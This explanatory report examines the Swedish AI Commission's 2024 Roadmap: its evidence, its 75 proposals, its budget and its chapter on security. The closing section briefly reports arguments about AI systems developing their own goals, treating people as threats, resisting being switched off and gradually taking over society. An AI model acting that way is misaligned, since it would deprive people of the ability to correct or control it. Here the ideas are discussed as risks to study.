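# The Swedish AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden (2024)

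## Who wrote the Roadmap, and what did it assume about the future of AI?

*The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden* (in Swedish, *AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige*) is a report on how Sweden should develop and use artificial intelligence. The AI Commission, a committee appointed by the Swedish government, delivered it on 26 November 2024. The AI Commission (2024) made 75 proposals, on topics from supercomputers and university research to secrecy law and adult education, and asked the government to base a national AI strategy on them. The report is nearly 70,000 words long and has many fact boxes, and each chapter opens with a short summary by ChatGPT. The English version is a machine translation with light human editing.

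The government set up the committee on 7 December 2023 to identify needs and propose measures to strengthen the development and use of AI in Sweden "in a sustainable and safe way". Carl-Henric Svanberg, then chairman of the truck maker Volvo and earlier chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson, chaired it. The ten other members included two professors, an information security specialist, an IT director, a head of public policy, an editor-in-chief and the president of a trade union. In January 2024 the committee itself added seven "high-level experts", among them the chief executives of Ericsson and Volvo, a former European head of the consultancy McKinsey, and the directors-general of the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency. Thirteen more experts, most of them officials, joined in April. Overall, the group had more people who run large organisations than people who build AI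 systems, which is consistent with the report's greater interest in using AI than in inventing it.

The committee held five full-day meetings and 23 digital ones, and met more than 150 organisations and other interested parties on over 200 occasions. It had until 1 July 2025 but finished seven months early, because its members thought political decisions were urgent. They wanted the spring budget of 2025 to include money for the proposals. In his foreword, Svanberg wrote that the pace of change made it impossible to wait for complete knowledge.

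In its haste, the committee published its November report without the impact assessment that Swedish rules require of government committees. To supply one, AI-kommissionen (2025), as the committee is called in Swedish, published a supplementary report in February 2025 under the same title in the official series of government inquiries, as SOU 2025:12. It contains a short impact assessment, with the Roadmap as an appendix. In November the committee had declined to estimate the total gains from its proposals, saying that no sufficiently reliable figures existed. In the supplement it cited a consultancy's calculation, commissioned by Google, that full use of generative AI could raise Sweden's annual GDP by about 9 per cent within ten years, against 2 per cent if adoption came late. It added that nobody could say exactly how far its own proposals matched the assumptions behind those numbers.

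### Was Sweden falling behind?

At its press conference, AI-kommissionen showed a slide explaining that it had reported early because things were moving fast, Sweden was behind and delay was dangerous. Its main evidence was the Global AI Index, in which the British news company Tortoise Media ranks countries by AI capacity. Sweden ranked 15th in 2020, 17th in 2023 and 25th of 83 countries in 2024, the latest edition the committee cited. Nine other EU countries ranked higher, including Finland and Denmark.

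Sweden's rank varied widely across the index's seven areas. It came 5th for operating environment (public trust, data protection and cybersecurity), 15th for talent, 18th for commercialisation, 19th for research, 21st for infrastructure, 30th for development (which covers patents and contributions to open-source software) and 57th for government strategy. The AI Commission called the government strategy ranking a crucial weakness. The ranking was consistent with what the Commission had heard in its meetings, where people complained above all about a lack of leadership.

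Sweden's overall fall looks smaller in points than in places. The United States scores 100 and China 54, but the scores below them are close together. Tenth place takes 24 points, Finland has 19, and Sweden, ten places below Finland, has 16. A small change in score can therefore move a country in this range down eight places. The index also favours large countries in some areas because it counts absolute numbers as well as numbers per head, though Singapore and Israel still reach the top ten.

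Other charts in the Roadmap are evidence against a general lag. Private investment in AI in 2023 was 0.259 per cent of Swedish GDP, a share second only to Israel's and just above that of the United States. That figure covers only one year, and a few large deals can change it in an economy of Sweden's size. Sweden also ranked seventh in AI start-ups per million inhabitants over the decade to 2023, and the committee found no general shortage of capital for young companies. But Sweden was not among the top 15 countries for AI patents per head.

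The committee relied on a 2023 Eurostat survey for its figures on firms' use of AI. Among the 18 European countries in its chart, Sweden ranked eighth for large enterprises, with 38 per cent using AI, compared with 53 per cent in Finland and Slovenia. For small enterprises, Sweden's share was 9 per cent, and nine countries were ahead. The committee concluded that Sweden lagged behind "many EU countries". Sweden did trail the leaders, but among large firms it was ahead of Germany (35 per cent) and France (21 per cent). In the Eurostat figures for 2024, published in January 2025, about 25 per cent of Swedish enterprises with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 10 per cent a year before, and only Denmark had a higher share in the EU. Part of this jump may be due to how firms understood the question, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Sweden was falling behind. The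 committee's evidence does support the narrower complaint that Sweden had capital, research and willing firms but little central direction.

### A technology like the railway

The whole Roadmap is based on the idea that AI will change society as the steam engine, electricity, telephony and IT did, and that Sweden has come through such shifts stronger before. Svanberg titled his foreword "We've done it before". The Roadmap's main example is the railways, in which the state invested heavily in the mid-nineteenth century, often on uncertain evidence, and Sweden began its rise from being one of Europe's poorest countries.

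The analogy with earlier technologies supports much of the Commission's reasoning, though it is a weaker guide to speed. A technology of this kind produces its benefits only when many other things change with it (skills, laws, power supply, the organisation of work), which is why the AI Commission described an "ecosystem" and warned that half the proposals would not give half the effect. But railways took decades to spread, while the Commission worried about a six-month delay in access to a new AI model. The Commission also named two ways AI differs from its predecessors. It reaches white-collar and highly educated workers, and it is an "invention of a method for invention", a tool that speeds up research itself. If the second point holds, the past is a poorer guide to the pace of change than the foreword makes it seem, and the Commission did not pursue this.

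The committee's central conclusion from the comparison was that the development of AI is "not fated". There are many possible futures, and which one Sweden gets depends on how Swedes act. A "passive and reactive approach is the worst and most risky option", since it leaves the future in the hands of others. The harm would come slowly, as Swedish firms found it harder to compete, incomes grew less, public services fell short, and people lost some of their trust in the state and their willingness to pay tax.

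The committee applied this argument about unequal risks in detail. It judged that too little state investment in training for employees would be a significantly worse problem than too much, and that some oversupply of computing power was preferable for the time being. It also warned that governments know little about where AI is going and may waste money on the wrong support. But it never tried to compare the consequences of moving early and wrongly with those of waiting a year. Sweden also controls less than the maxim suggests. It can choose how it uses AI, but the committee's own account of where AI comes from leaves the country little say over what the technology becomes.

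### Value in use, on other countries' platforms

That account takes the form of a value chain with five steps:

1. Basic research and algorithms, such as the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind today's language models.
2. Infrastructure: specialised chips, data centres and cloud services.
3. Large pre-trained models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
4. Platforms and tools that let others build AI into their own products.
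5. Use of those tools in factories, hospitals, shops and public agencies.

The United States and China dominate the first steps, which need enormous capital. The AI Commission argued that the last two steps create the greatest economic and social value, and that a small country can compete in them. It gave four reasons. A platform can serve many industries (scalability). It improves as more people use it (network effects). Real problems get solved only where somebody applies the tool. Applying it takes only a computer, data, knowledge and good ideas, and doesn't require owning a supercomputer.

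The committee offered no figures for how revenue or profit divides along the chain, so the claim rests on these four reasons. Problem solving and easy availability favour the user, but scalability and network effects favour the platform owners, most of which are American. The Roadmap also says in its chapter on innovation that network effects make it easy for the first mover to become dominant. Sweden may well create much value by using AI and still pay a large part of it to suppliers abroad.

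The committee acknowledged that Sweden would probably rely on American tools "for a considerable time". It reported that three American companies held two thirds of the European cloud market, while European companies held 2 per cent, and that the EU accounted for less than a tenth of world investment in AI platforms. The committee wanted some domestic capacity for sensitive uses, but it was more worried about being cut off from foreign technology than about depending on it.

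The Roadmap gave two examples of Europeans being cut off from new models. Google launched its Gemini model in December 2023 everywhere but in the EU, and in July 2024 Meta announced that it would keep its newest multimodal model (one that handles images and sound as well as text) out of Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. Google's delay was short. It opened Gemini to European users of its chatbot in February 2024, nine months before the committee reported. Meta's restriction lasted longer, and its licence for the Llama 4 models of April 2025 still withheld the multimodal versions from companies based in the EU. Delay was a real problem with some suppliers, but these two cases do not show that European users generally receive the best models half a year late.

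### Jobs, electricity and welfare

The AI Commission again relied on history to predict AI's effect on the labour market. Earlier technology shifts had left total employment unchanged in the long run, though some groups lost their work, and the Commission expected the same of AI. It cited American estimates that AI may affect some tasks of 80 per cent of all employed people, including 20 per cent who may be affected more significantly. These figures closely resemble those in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), which counted the workers for whom language models could speed up at least half of their tasks. Workers in that group may gain or lose from AI. Swedish data suggested that people with less education would benefit more than graduates, a reversal of the pattern under earlier automation, but the differences were small and the researchers were cautious.

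A fact box in the same chapter mentions that much research is under way on whether the historical pattern will hold. Early results from 2025 conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll data and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Denmark is the closer comparison for Sweden, but the American finding concerns people at the start of their careers, and the Roadmap's labour-market measures mostly address people who already have a job or have lost one. The committee's assumption was about the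 long run, which neither study can settle.

The committee's assumption about electricity had the least support in the text but has held up best since. The committee considered it "reasonable to assume" that AI would use one or a few per cent of the world's electricity. It gave no source for the figure, but noted that the computing power used for AI had multiplied every year and that chips and algorithms kept becoming more efficient. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) estimated that all data centres, not only those for AI, used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected that they would use just under 3 per cent in 2030.

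A world average is a poor guide to one country, though, and Sweden aims to attract data centres with cheap, fossil-free power. Swedish authorities expected national consumption to rise from 140 TWh a year to between 200 and 340 TWh by 2045. Their scenarios, made before the breakthrough of generative AI, allowed for data centres to use up to 21 TWh more, which equals 15 per cent of Sweden's current consumption. The committee knew of the risk and cited Ireland, where the growth of data centres had led to a halt on new ones in Dublin until 2028.

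The committee wrote in the Roadmap that "within a few years" Sweden's public sector must deliver 125 per cent of today's welfare with 75 per cent of today's staff. Taken literally, this would require each employee to produce two thirds more. These figures come from a 2024 report by Torell, Berbyuk-Lindström and Magnusson on digitalisation and governance in a single municipality, Halmstad. In the committee's own population figures, the number of people over 80 rises by 49 per cent during the 2020s and the number of working age by 4 per cent. That means heavy pressure on care for the elderly, but it does not explain why staff numbers should fall by a quarter.

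The savings that the committee quoted also fall far short of filling such a gap. The Agency for Digital Government and McKinsey had estimated in 2020 that AI could save the public sector some SEK 140 billion a year, about 5 per cent of public spending, before the costs of introducing it. The committee thought the potential had grown since then, and gave some striking examples. The National Courts Administration estimated that its translation service cut costs by 90 per cent. In a test with 20 people in Sundsvall, sensors in a nursing home reduced falls by 77 per cent. From this, the municipality calculated savings of SEK 8 billion a year for the whole country.

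The best evidence came from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 80,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 20 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent less reading to do. The result has held up in the full data from about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings was 12 per cent lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Reading X-rays is also an unusually good fit for AI, and most of the work that an ageing population brings is lifting, washing, feeding and keeping people company.

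### Visions instead of scenarios

The AI Commission wrote that there are many futures but described one, a society in which AI is "a tool at the service of citizens", and warned of what would follow if Sweden failed to act. People who study the future professionally tend to use several scenarios or attach dates and probabilities to what they expect, but the Commission did neither. Its supplementary report contains the required baseline without new measures, in which AI governance stays fragmented, small municipalities lack the means to use the technology, and Sweden slips further behind countries that invest. Swedish policy differs between the baseline and the vision, but AI advances in the same way in both. Apart from a short passage on artificial general intelligence, the Commission did not ask what would change if progress stalled or went much faster than in 2024.

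The Roadmap has boxes headed "Vision" instead of scenarios. One describes a personal AI teacher that has unlimited time, adapts to each pupil, never makes anyone feel stupid for asking again, and evens out the advantage that children of graduates have at school. The main text is more careful and supports AI in teaching only where research shows that pupils learn from it. The committee could not propose any steps towards this vision because its instructions excluded schools. Another box describes visiting professors tackling the ten most important problems for society in the AI field, announced in connection with the Nobel celebrations.

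The Roadmap's longest vision is a "Swedish health model", a large AI model trained on patient records, quality registers and genetic databases, which would support diagnosis and predict the course of diseases. The committee compared its scale to the Apollo programme and described a foundation, a legal and ethical committee and a research centre that would run it. Sweden has a real advantage here because its health data are extensive and personal identity numbers make them easy to link. The committee wrote that the cost "could be" SEK 5 billion over five years, or about four per cent of Sweden's annual healthcare budget, a figure that compares five years of spending with one year of budget. The Roadmap's cost table does not include this sum, and its whole line for innovation is SEK 540 million over the same period.

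A committee that distrusts forecasts, as this one did, may do better to act and then watch closely what happens. The Roadmap asked for regular reports on computing power, energy use and the effects of AI on jobs, so that the government could adjust as it went. It did not say what those reports would have to show before anyone changed course. Its only firm dates for the future are 2030 targets for Sweden's place in the Global AI Index.

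## What did it propose, and what would it cost?

Many of the 75 proposals have no price. In these, the commission asks the government to open an inquiry, give an agency a new task or argue for something in Brussels. The rest would cost the state SEK 11.5 billion over five years and SEK 16.7 billion over ten. The five-year figure works out to about SEK 2.3 billion a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of Swedish public spending. Only some of the proposals depend on each other, although Svanberg said in Ericsson's *AI Commission delivers urgent roadmap to Swedish Government* (2024) that "The list of suggestions is not a smorgasbord." For example, a shared AI platform for municipalities is of little use if they can't legally share data, but a programme for young researchers would work about as well without the platform or the data sharing.

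### A task force next to the Prime Minister

The AI Commission attributed Sweden's weak leadership on AI partly to how the country is governed. Ministers delegate much to agencies, municipalities and regions, which decide for themselves how to use the technology. The Commission thought this worked well in normal times but badly when one technology affects every sector at once. It wanted more central control for a limited period, much as a hospital switches to emergency mode in a crisis.

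A task force at the Prime Minister's Office would direct the government's work on AI. Its chair would be a state secretary, the political appointee who ranks just below a minister. It would link politicians with the officials who handle individual issues, consult business, unions, municipalities and regions, and check every year what the government had done. An evaluation after five years would show whether responsibility for AI could return to ordinary administration. The budget for leadership is SEK 35 million a year for five years and nothing after that, so the committee seems to have expected the task force to close.

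The task force's first job would be to prepare the national AI strategy, which the government was to adopt in spring 2025. Other chapters added tasks such as negotiating with suppliers of AI tools and choosing an agency to run the AI Hub. Without the task force, nobody would start parts of the skills programme.

The Commission took its indicators of progress from the Global AI Index, using both the overall ranking and its seven areas. In its supplement, the Commission stressed that a better ranking was a way to measure success, not the goal. The index is still an odd choice, because Sweden could carry out every proposal and fall in the ranking if other countries did more. Adopting a strategy would also probably raise Sweden's position in the area of government strategy, whatever the strategy achieved. None of the seven areas is devoted to how much hospitals, municipalities and ordinary firms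 use AI, although the Roadmap is mostly about increasing that use.

### Free tools for everyone, but no school reform

In 2023, 30 per cent of Swedes used an AI tool. The share was 60 per cent among those aged 18 to 34 and 5 per cent among those aged 65 to 84. To narrow such gaps, the AI Commission proposed "AI for all", a reform that would give every citizen free access to a selection of vetted AI services. The Commission based the idea on the home-PC reform of 1998, a tax break that let employees lease a computer cheaply through their employer. Public libraries and government service centres would also offer the tools, with staff to help.

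The Roadmap doesn't estimate the cost of free access, and the skills line in its cost table adds up exactly without it. The task force was to choose the services, negotiate with the suppliers, and set a cost ceiling and a time limit for the offer. Even at SEK 10 a month for each of Sweden's roughly eight million adults, free access would cost almost SEK 1 billion a year, more than the Roadmap's total annual sum for research.

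People would find the tools through the AI Hub, a national website that would also list AI courses and forecasts of the skills employers will need. The committee thought this information was generally available but scattered among many bodies. The Public Employment Service would regularly forecast AI's effect on jobs, and a research institute would summarise the evidence each year. Universities and other educators would develop short courses, preferably free and digital, for people already at work. The Hub would cost SEK 10 million a year. The committee also wanted everyone registered as unemployed to take AI courses, and the existing labour-market policy budget would have to cover them.

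Most of the money for skills would go to university teaching, courses for working people and public education. Universities would receive SEK 750 million over three years so that their teachers could learn about AI and bring it into every degree programme, from law to biology. Another SEK 250 million would pay to develop courses for working people. Folk high schools, study associations, libraries and two agencies would share SEK 200 million a year for five years to reach the general public.

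The programme leaves out schools, as the committee's instructions required, though the committee came close to including them when it asked the government to consider free AI services for pupils and teachers.

### One workshop for 678 public bodies

Sweden has 367 government agencies, 21 regions and 290 municipalities, and few of them have the staff or systems to develop AI on their own. A small municipality has the same duties as Stockholm. The AI Workshop would give all of them a common, secure platform for building, sharing and using AI services. The Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency would run it, and joining would be voluntary.

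The AI Commission described how two users might proceed. A small municipality with no AI experience would first get a visit from a team of experts, who would help it work out what it needed. (The Roadmap calls this team the "AI Task Force", but it is separate from the group at the Prime Minister's Office.) The municipality would then choose from a catalogue of ready-made services, such as translation, transcription or the removal of personal details from documents, sign an agreement electronically and pay a low fee. A region with a new idea would check whether anyone had already solved the problem. If not, it would get legal guidance from two agencies and a virtual workspace with AI models and tools, where it could develop the service alone or with others that needed it.

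The saving comes from building a service once for many public bodies. The National Courts Administration estimated that a tool for anonymising documents could save it up to 220 work-years, or about SEK 300 million a year. Many other public bodies also have to anonymise documents.

The Workshop would cost SEK 145 million in its first year, for analysis, recruitment and a simple test environment, and SEK 500 million in each of the next four. After that, fees based on each user's size would cover most of the cost. According to AI-kommissionen, the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency produced these figures, and the heads of both agencies were among the committee's high-level experts. The two agencies have more experience than most of running IT for other public bodies, but they would also receive the money, and the supplement mentions no outside check of the estimates.

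### Reversing the secrecy rule

The Secrecy Act restricts much of the data the Workshop needs. An authority may not share secret information with another authority, or even between its own independent branches, unless a law or ordinance specifically allows it. Parliament intended this to protect privacy and prevent abuse, but over the years it has added so many exceptions that the AI Commission called the result a patchwork. The exceptions also tend to cover one case at a time, while many uses of AI routinely need large amounts of data.

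The AI Commission proposed an inquiry into reversing the rule, so that authorities could exchange information about individuals unless the law said otherwise. The government would have to specify which kinds of secrecy should remain. In September 2024, another government committee had concluded that such a reversal would be the best solution, but its mandate did not let it propose one. It instead suggested a narrower rule that would let authorities share secret information when they needed it to stop fraud and other offences, or to handle cases that the law requires them to handle. That rule left out health care, and the AI Commission asked the government to consider including it, for example when shared data would help doctors make a diagnosis.

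In precision medicine, for example, doctors tailor a treatment to a patient's genes, so they need to compare that patient with others. But the Patient Data Act does not expressly let them open one person's records to treat another.

Reversing the Secrecy Act would still leave the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, in force, so the committee proposed two further inquiries. One would design a single framework law to replace the separate rules on personal data that now apply to different agencies. The other would examine whether Swedish courts and authorities read the GDPR more strictly than those of other countries. The committee had heard this complaint in many meetings but had not tested it.

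The committee argued that the old rules date from a time when sharing data brought much smaller benefits, so the balance should shift toward sharing. Its point about the benefits is fair, but it gave less attention to the harm from misuse, which grows as AI makes it easier to draw conclusions about people from combined registers. To address this, it mainly proposed more research on techniques that protect privacy, such as training a model where the data are stored so that the raw data never have to move.

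Cloud services raise a related problem. Since 2023 an authority may give a supplier secret information for "mere technical processing or storage", unless this is inappropriate in the circumstances. It is uncertain whether that covers a cloud service that analyses the information with AI. The committee wanted a broader rule that makes clear when public bodies may use such services.

These legal changes would cost little to introduce. The whole budget for data is SEK 4 million a year, which would fund a function at Statistics Sweden that helps people find public data.

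### Researchers and computers

The largest sum would go to research. The AI Commission proposed centres of excellence that would bring universities, companies and public bodies together, and graduate schools where doctoral students in any field would learn to use AI in their own subject. It also wanted "combined positions", in which a researcher works partly at a university and partly for a company or authority that pays half the cost. Universities would compete for the money through the Swedish Research Council.

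With the unit costs that AI-kommissionen gave in the supplement, most of the research budget can be rebuilt item by item:

- Three centres at SEK 100 million each per year: 300 million a year.
- 600 doctoral students at SEK 1 million a year for four years, spread over ten years: 240 million a year.
- 200 postdoctoral researchers at SEK 1.25 million a year for two years, spread over ten years: 50 million a year.
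- 50 visiting professors at SEK 6 million each, spread over ten years: 30 million a year.
- 500 combined positions for SEK 350 million in total, spread over ten years: 35 million a year.

Together they would cost SEK 655 million a year, or 6.55 billion over ten years. That is about the same as the SEK 6.5 billion budget, running until 2031, of WASP, the AI research programme that the private Wallenberg foundations started in 2015. WASP also aims for 600 doctorates. The state would in effect fund a second programme of that size, with more of the money going to subjects outside computer science.

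Many researchers train AI models on Berzelius, a supercomputer in Linköping that the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation bought. It normally runs at full capacity around the clock, and users may queue for days. The committee proposed SEK 300 million for more capacity to train models and SEK 200 million for capacity to run finished ones, which must answer many users within a fraction of a second. Each would then cost another SEK 25 million a year. The committee argued that renting from a cloud company is easier, but that owning the machines is cheaper if they are kept busy, and that it guarantees some capacity in a crisis.

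The third part of the computing budget is an AI Factory, an EU-funded centre that offers companies and researchers computing power, training and advice, with small firms as a main target group. Only countries that host one of the EU's shared supercomputers can apply, and Sweden qualified through Arrhenius, a new machine planned for Linköping. Sweden would put in €30 million to obtain €20 million from the EU, then pay €10 million a year for four years to run the centre. Users throughout the EU would have access to the part the EU paid for.

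*The AI Commission* (2024), from the national supercomputing organisation NAISS, put the computing proposals at around SEK 1.8 billion over ten years. NAISS's incoming director, Erik Lindahl, agreed entirely with the committee, which is unsurprising since NAISS stood to gain from the proposals. The sum is small by commercial standards. At the time, the American cloud company CoreWeave and its Swedish partner were investing SEK 8 billion in a single data centre in Falun.

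### Sandboxes, risk capital and attachés

Young companies faced no general shortage of capital, so the committee kept its proposals on innovation modest. The largest was SEK 100 million a year for five years, through the innovation agency Vinnova and the state-owned financier Almi. The money would go to firms whose technology is too risky, or whose market is too small, for private capital. One example is a firm developing a tool for a problem that only Swedish health care has.

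Companies complained more about unclear rules than about money. The AI Commission therefore wanted to expand the regulatory sandbox at the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, where organisations test new products with guidance from the regulator. Any company could also ask whether its AI system complied with data protection law and get an answer within four weeks. The answer would not be binding, so a cautious company might still hesitate. The service would cost SEK 8 million a year, and a similar service for public bodies would cost another SEK 8 million.

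The committee also asked for a national coordinator for large language models in Swedish, who would have to settle a dispute over copyright. The National Library holds a copy of almost everything printed in Sweden since 1661 and believes the law lets it train models on this material, but several rights holders disagree. The coordinator would develop a system for paying them.

The committee wanted more Swedes in the EU institutions, especially the new AI Office, and more uniform application of the GDPR and the EU AI Act across member states. It also proposed posting more technical attachés abroad to build ties with leading AI countries and work to ensure that new AI tools reach Sweden at the same time as the rest of the world. However, it is hard to see how a Swedish attaché would influence an American company's launch plans.

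Most of the international budget would help Swedish organisations take part in Digital Europe, an EU programme that pays only part of each project's cost. The state would add SEK 160 million a year, plus a reserve of SEK 50 million.

### The bill

The costs by area, in millions of kronor, are as follows.

| Area | Years 1–5 | Years 1–10 | Largest items |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Research | 3,275 | 6,550 | Centres of excellence, doctoral students |
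| Public sector | 2,205 | 2,265 | AI Workshop |
| Skills | 2,112 | 2,197 | University teachers, public education |
| Computing power | 1,505 | 1,755 | Supercomputing, AI Factory |
| International positions | 1,105 | 2,180 | Digital Europe |
| Innovation | 540 | 580 | Support for risky start-ups |
| Security | 450 | 850 | Cybersecurity research, Institute for AI Security |
| Leadership and governance | 175 | 175 | Task force |
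| Inquiries | 120 | 120 | Standard cost per inquiry |
| Data | 20 | 40 | Guidance at Statistics Sweden |
| **Total** | **11,507** | **16,712** | |

Ericsson, whose chief executive signed the Roadmap, reported a cost of SEK 12.5 billion over five years, a billion more than the total in the table. It also gave a figure of about SEK 2.5 billion a year, and the higher total is probably this rounded figure multiplied by five. In the table, the cost averages SEK 2.5 billion a year for the first three years but is just under 2 billion in each of the last two. The difference is not due to a later revision, since AI-kommissionen repeated the sum of SEK 11,507 million in February 2025.

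The ten-year total is less reliable than the five-year one. It includes no grants for the AI Workshop after the fifth year, because users are to pay for it by then. But those users are agencies, regions and municipalities, so the money would still be public. If running costs stayed at SEK 500 million a year, that would add SEK 2.5 billion. The total also leaves out some of the inquiries that the committee asked for, and whatever they might lead to. Another assumption could make the total too high, because it includes ten years of support for Digital Europe, although the programme ends in 2027.

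All the figures are gross, and the AI Commission gave no total for the benefits. AI might save the public sector SEK 140 billion a year, before the costs of introducing it, and 2 per cent of that would cover the whole programme. But the table includes only a small part of what hundreds of public bodies would have to spend on their own systems, staff and training.

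## How did it treat safety and existential risk?

The Roadmap proposes SEK 450 million for security, about 4 per cent of its five-year budget. Its seven-page chapter on the subject, "AI and societal security", covers risks from foreign disinformation to human extinction. Swedish uses one word, *säkerhet*, for both safety (protection against accidents, including AI that goes wrong) and security (protection against people who mean harm), and most of the chapter is about security.

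### Enemies, criminals and accidents

The AI Commission began with the war in Ukraine and what it called the most serious security situation in many decades, probably since the Second World War. Hostile states threaten Sweden with cyberattacks, sabotage, influence campaigns and espionage, and they already use AI. Disinformation seemed the most obvious use, because AI can quickly produce large amounts of text, sound and video adapted to each recipient. The Commission feared its effect on elections and on people's will to defend the country.

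The Commission said that weapons that kill without a human decision pose obvious risks, and that the continued lack of clear international rules was a problem. It proposed nothing about such weapons, and the chapter has no specific measure against disinformation. The Commission relied mainly on public education, and elsewhere in the Roadmap it called knowledge "the first and perhaps most important line of defence" against malicious AI.

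Two of the dangers the Roadmap for Sweden listed come from the technology itself. Changes in data that are too small for a person to notice can make an AI system decide wrongly, which is serious in a self-driving vehicle or a weapon. Automated security systems may also react so fast that they escalate a conflict before anyone understands what is happening, in which case people would have lost control of an AI system even without artificial general intelligence.

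The Commission cited a police estimate that the criminal economy is worth SEK 100–150 billion a year. AI makes it easier to deceive authorities and hide financial crime, and it could help a lone extremist plan an attack. The police could also use AI to analyse court data with data from the Tax Agency, the Social Insurance Agency and social services. The Commission wrote that broad and uncritical use of this kind has no place in a liberal democracy, and trusted the EU AI Act to prevent it. This relies heavily on the Act, since the Commission also wanted data sharing between authorities to be the general rule.

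Seven out of ten IT incidents reported to the Civil Contingencies Agency in 2023 had causes other than hostile action, such as mistakes and system failures. An emergency hospital can go back to paper records when its computers stop. The Commission pointed out that this may no longer be possible once AI does much of the work, because the workload would be unmanageable without it. If the AI failed, public bodies would have to concentrate on basic needs such as electricity, food and benefit payments, and the law would have to let them temporarily set aside ordinary rules.

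This is the best argument in the chapter, but it creates a problem for the rest of the Roadmap. If the public sector managed with a quarter fewer staff, the people needed to take over manually would no longer work there. The Commission asked the government to ensure good contingency planning and to include AI scenarios in national security exercises, but it set aside no money for either.

The Commission was pragmatic about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. Solidarity between allies broke down over vaccines and protective equipment during the pandemic, and the next shortage could be of computing power. The Commission therefore said that those who run essential services should consider Sweden's digital sovereignty before they use AI. But a country of Sweden's size can't be self-sufficient, and the Commission noted that keeping a copy of key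 data in a foreign cloud may make society more resilient than relying on a Swedish data centre alone. It left that choice to be made case by case.

The Roadmap suggested that each sector write its own ethical guidelines for AI, building on existing codes for lawyers, accountants and doctors and taking children's rights into account. Such codes bind the people who use AI at work but do little to constrain the companies that build it.

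### An institute with a duty to reassure

The largest new body proposed in the chapter is the Institute for AI Security, an independent authority that would be placed close to KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It would conduct and promote research on AI risks, write guidelines for safe use and development, and publish an annual report on the most important issues, with recommendations for handling them.

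An expert council would advise both the institute and the government. The Commission named five authorities for it: the signals intelligence agency, the Armed Forces, the Security Service, the Civil Contingencies Agency and the Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign disinformation. Universities and business would also have seats. With that council and a cybersecurity research centre next door, the institute would probably have leaned towards national security and cybersecurity.

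The proposed institute's English name sounds narrower than its Swedish one. The Commission used the same term, *institut för AI-säkerhet*, for the institute it proposed and for the existing ones in Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which at the time called themselves AI safety institutes. The Swedish institute would work with them. Ten countries and the EU had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on standards, research and testing, and the Commission thought Sweden could take a leading role.

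The institute would also form partnerships with the large AI companies and could accept outside money, including private grants to its research fund. Funders would have no say over methods, results or publication. That is a sensible safeguard, but the institute would still depend on the companies for permission to test their unreleased models.

The institute would cost SEK 30 million a year, plus a one-time research fund of SEK 50 million in the first year, for a total of SEK 200 million over five years. The other SEK 250 million in the security budget would go to research on AI and cybersecurity at KTH, at SEK 50 million a year. Researchers there would study how AI can find flaws in code, test systems by attacking them, and defend networks automatically. They would also study how attackers could use language models to write attack code.

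SEK 30 million is a small sum for the institute's list of duties. At the Commission's rate for postdoctoral researchers, the grant would pay for 24 of them and nothing else. The Commission also proposed that the institute be able to host a high-tech testing laboratory, as part of the proposed investment in computing power. But the listed items use up the whole computing budget and none is specifically for a laboratory, so it would presumably have to share machines with other researchers.

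The Commission said the institute should have an unusual duty, a clear remit to point out when its research showed that a risk was "imaginary or exaggerated". The Commission wanted the debate to rest on facts and society's resources to go to real risks, and a research body ought to be able to report that a fear is unfounded. The institute could also find that AI is more dangerous than people think, since its main task was to bring actual risks to light, but the Commission wrote no matching instruction for risks that the public or the government underestimates. It also gave "to address concerns about AI" as one reason for founding the institute, so it seems to have expected that part of the work would be to reassure people.

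KTH, a university that stood to gain from these proposals, largely supported the Commission's report in its consultation response, *Färdplan för Sverige* (2025). It stressed the need to act quickly on AI's problems and opportunities, and not only analyse them.

### Two paragraphs on human extinction

The chapter ends with two paragraphs headed "AI - an existential risk?" The Commission defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) there as software that handles many different kinds of tasks and problems and does so much better than the systems of 2024. It thought AGI might come eventually, and noted that some people expected it within a few years.

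The definition sets a low bar, which the strongest models of December 2026 probably meet. A more common definition requires AI to match or exceed humans at every relevant mental task. Olle Häggström, a mathematics professor at Chalmers University of Technology and a prominent Swedish writer on AI risk, has come to think that even this definition confuses more than it helps. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), Häggström (2025) argued that the important threshold is when AI becomes good enough at the skills needed to take power, such as language and programming, even if it cannot tie a shoelace.

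The AI Commission gave the case for existential risk in a few sentences. AI systems might develop a will of their own, see people as a threat to their survival or goals, and be too capable for anyone to stop. The worry doesn't depend on this version, which sounds the most like science fiction, because a slightly wrong goal would be enough without any hostility. Häggström quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 imagined a machine that its makers could no longer switch off and concluded that they had better be sure its purpose was the one they really wanted.

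Häggström also described a slower process that researchers call gradual disempowerment. Companies and authorities remove people from decisions because the machines do better without them, competitors have to follow, and in the end people no longer take part in running society. The Commission had a similar worry that public services couldn't go back to working without AI, but it did not connect the two.

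The Roadmap was just as brief about a pause in AI development. It mentioned that those who warn of existential risk have proposed one, then reported an unattributed objection that a pause would only favour malicious actors, because they would ignore it. The objection is strong when it concerns states, since the United States and China would find it hard to check on each other. It is weaker for other malicious actors, few of whom have the capital to develop the most powerful models, let alone in secret. The objection also leaves out that a pause would give researchers time to work on safety.

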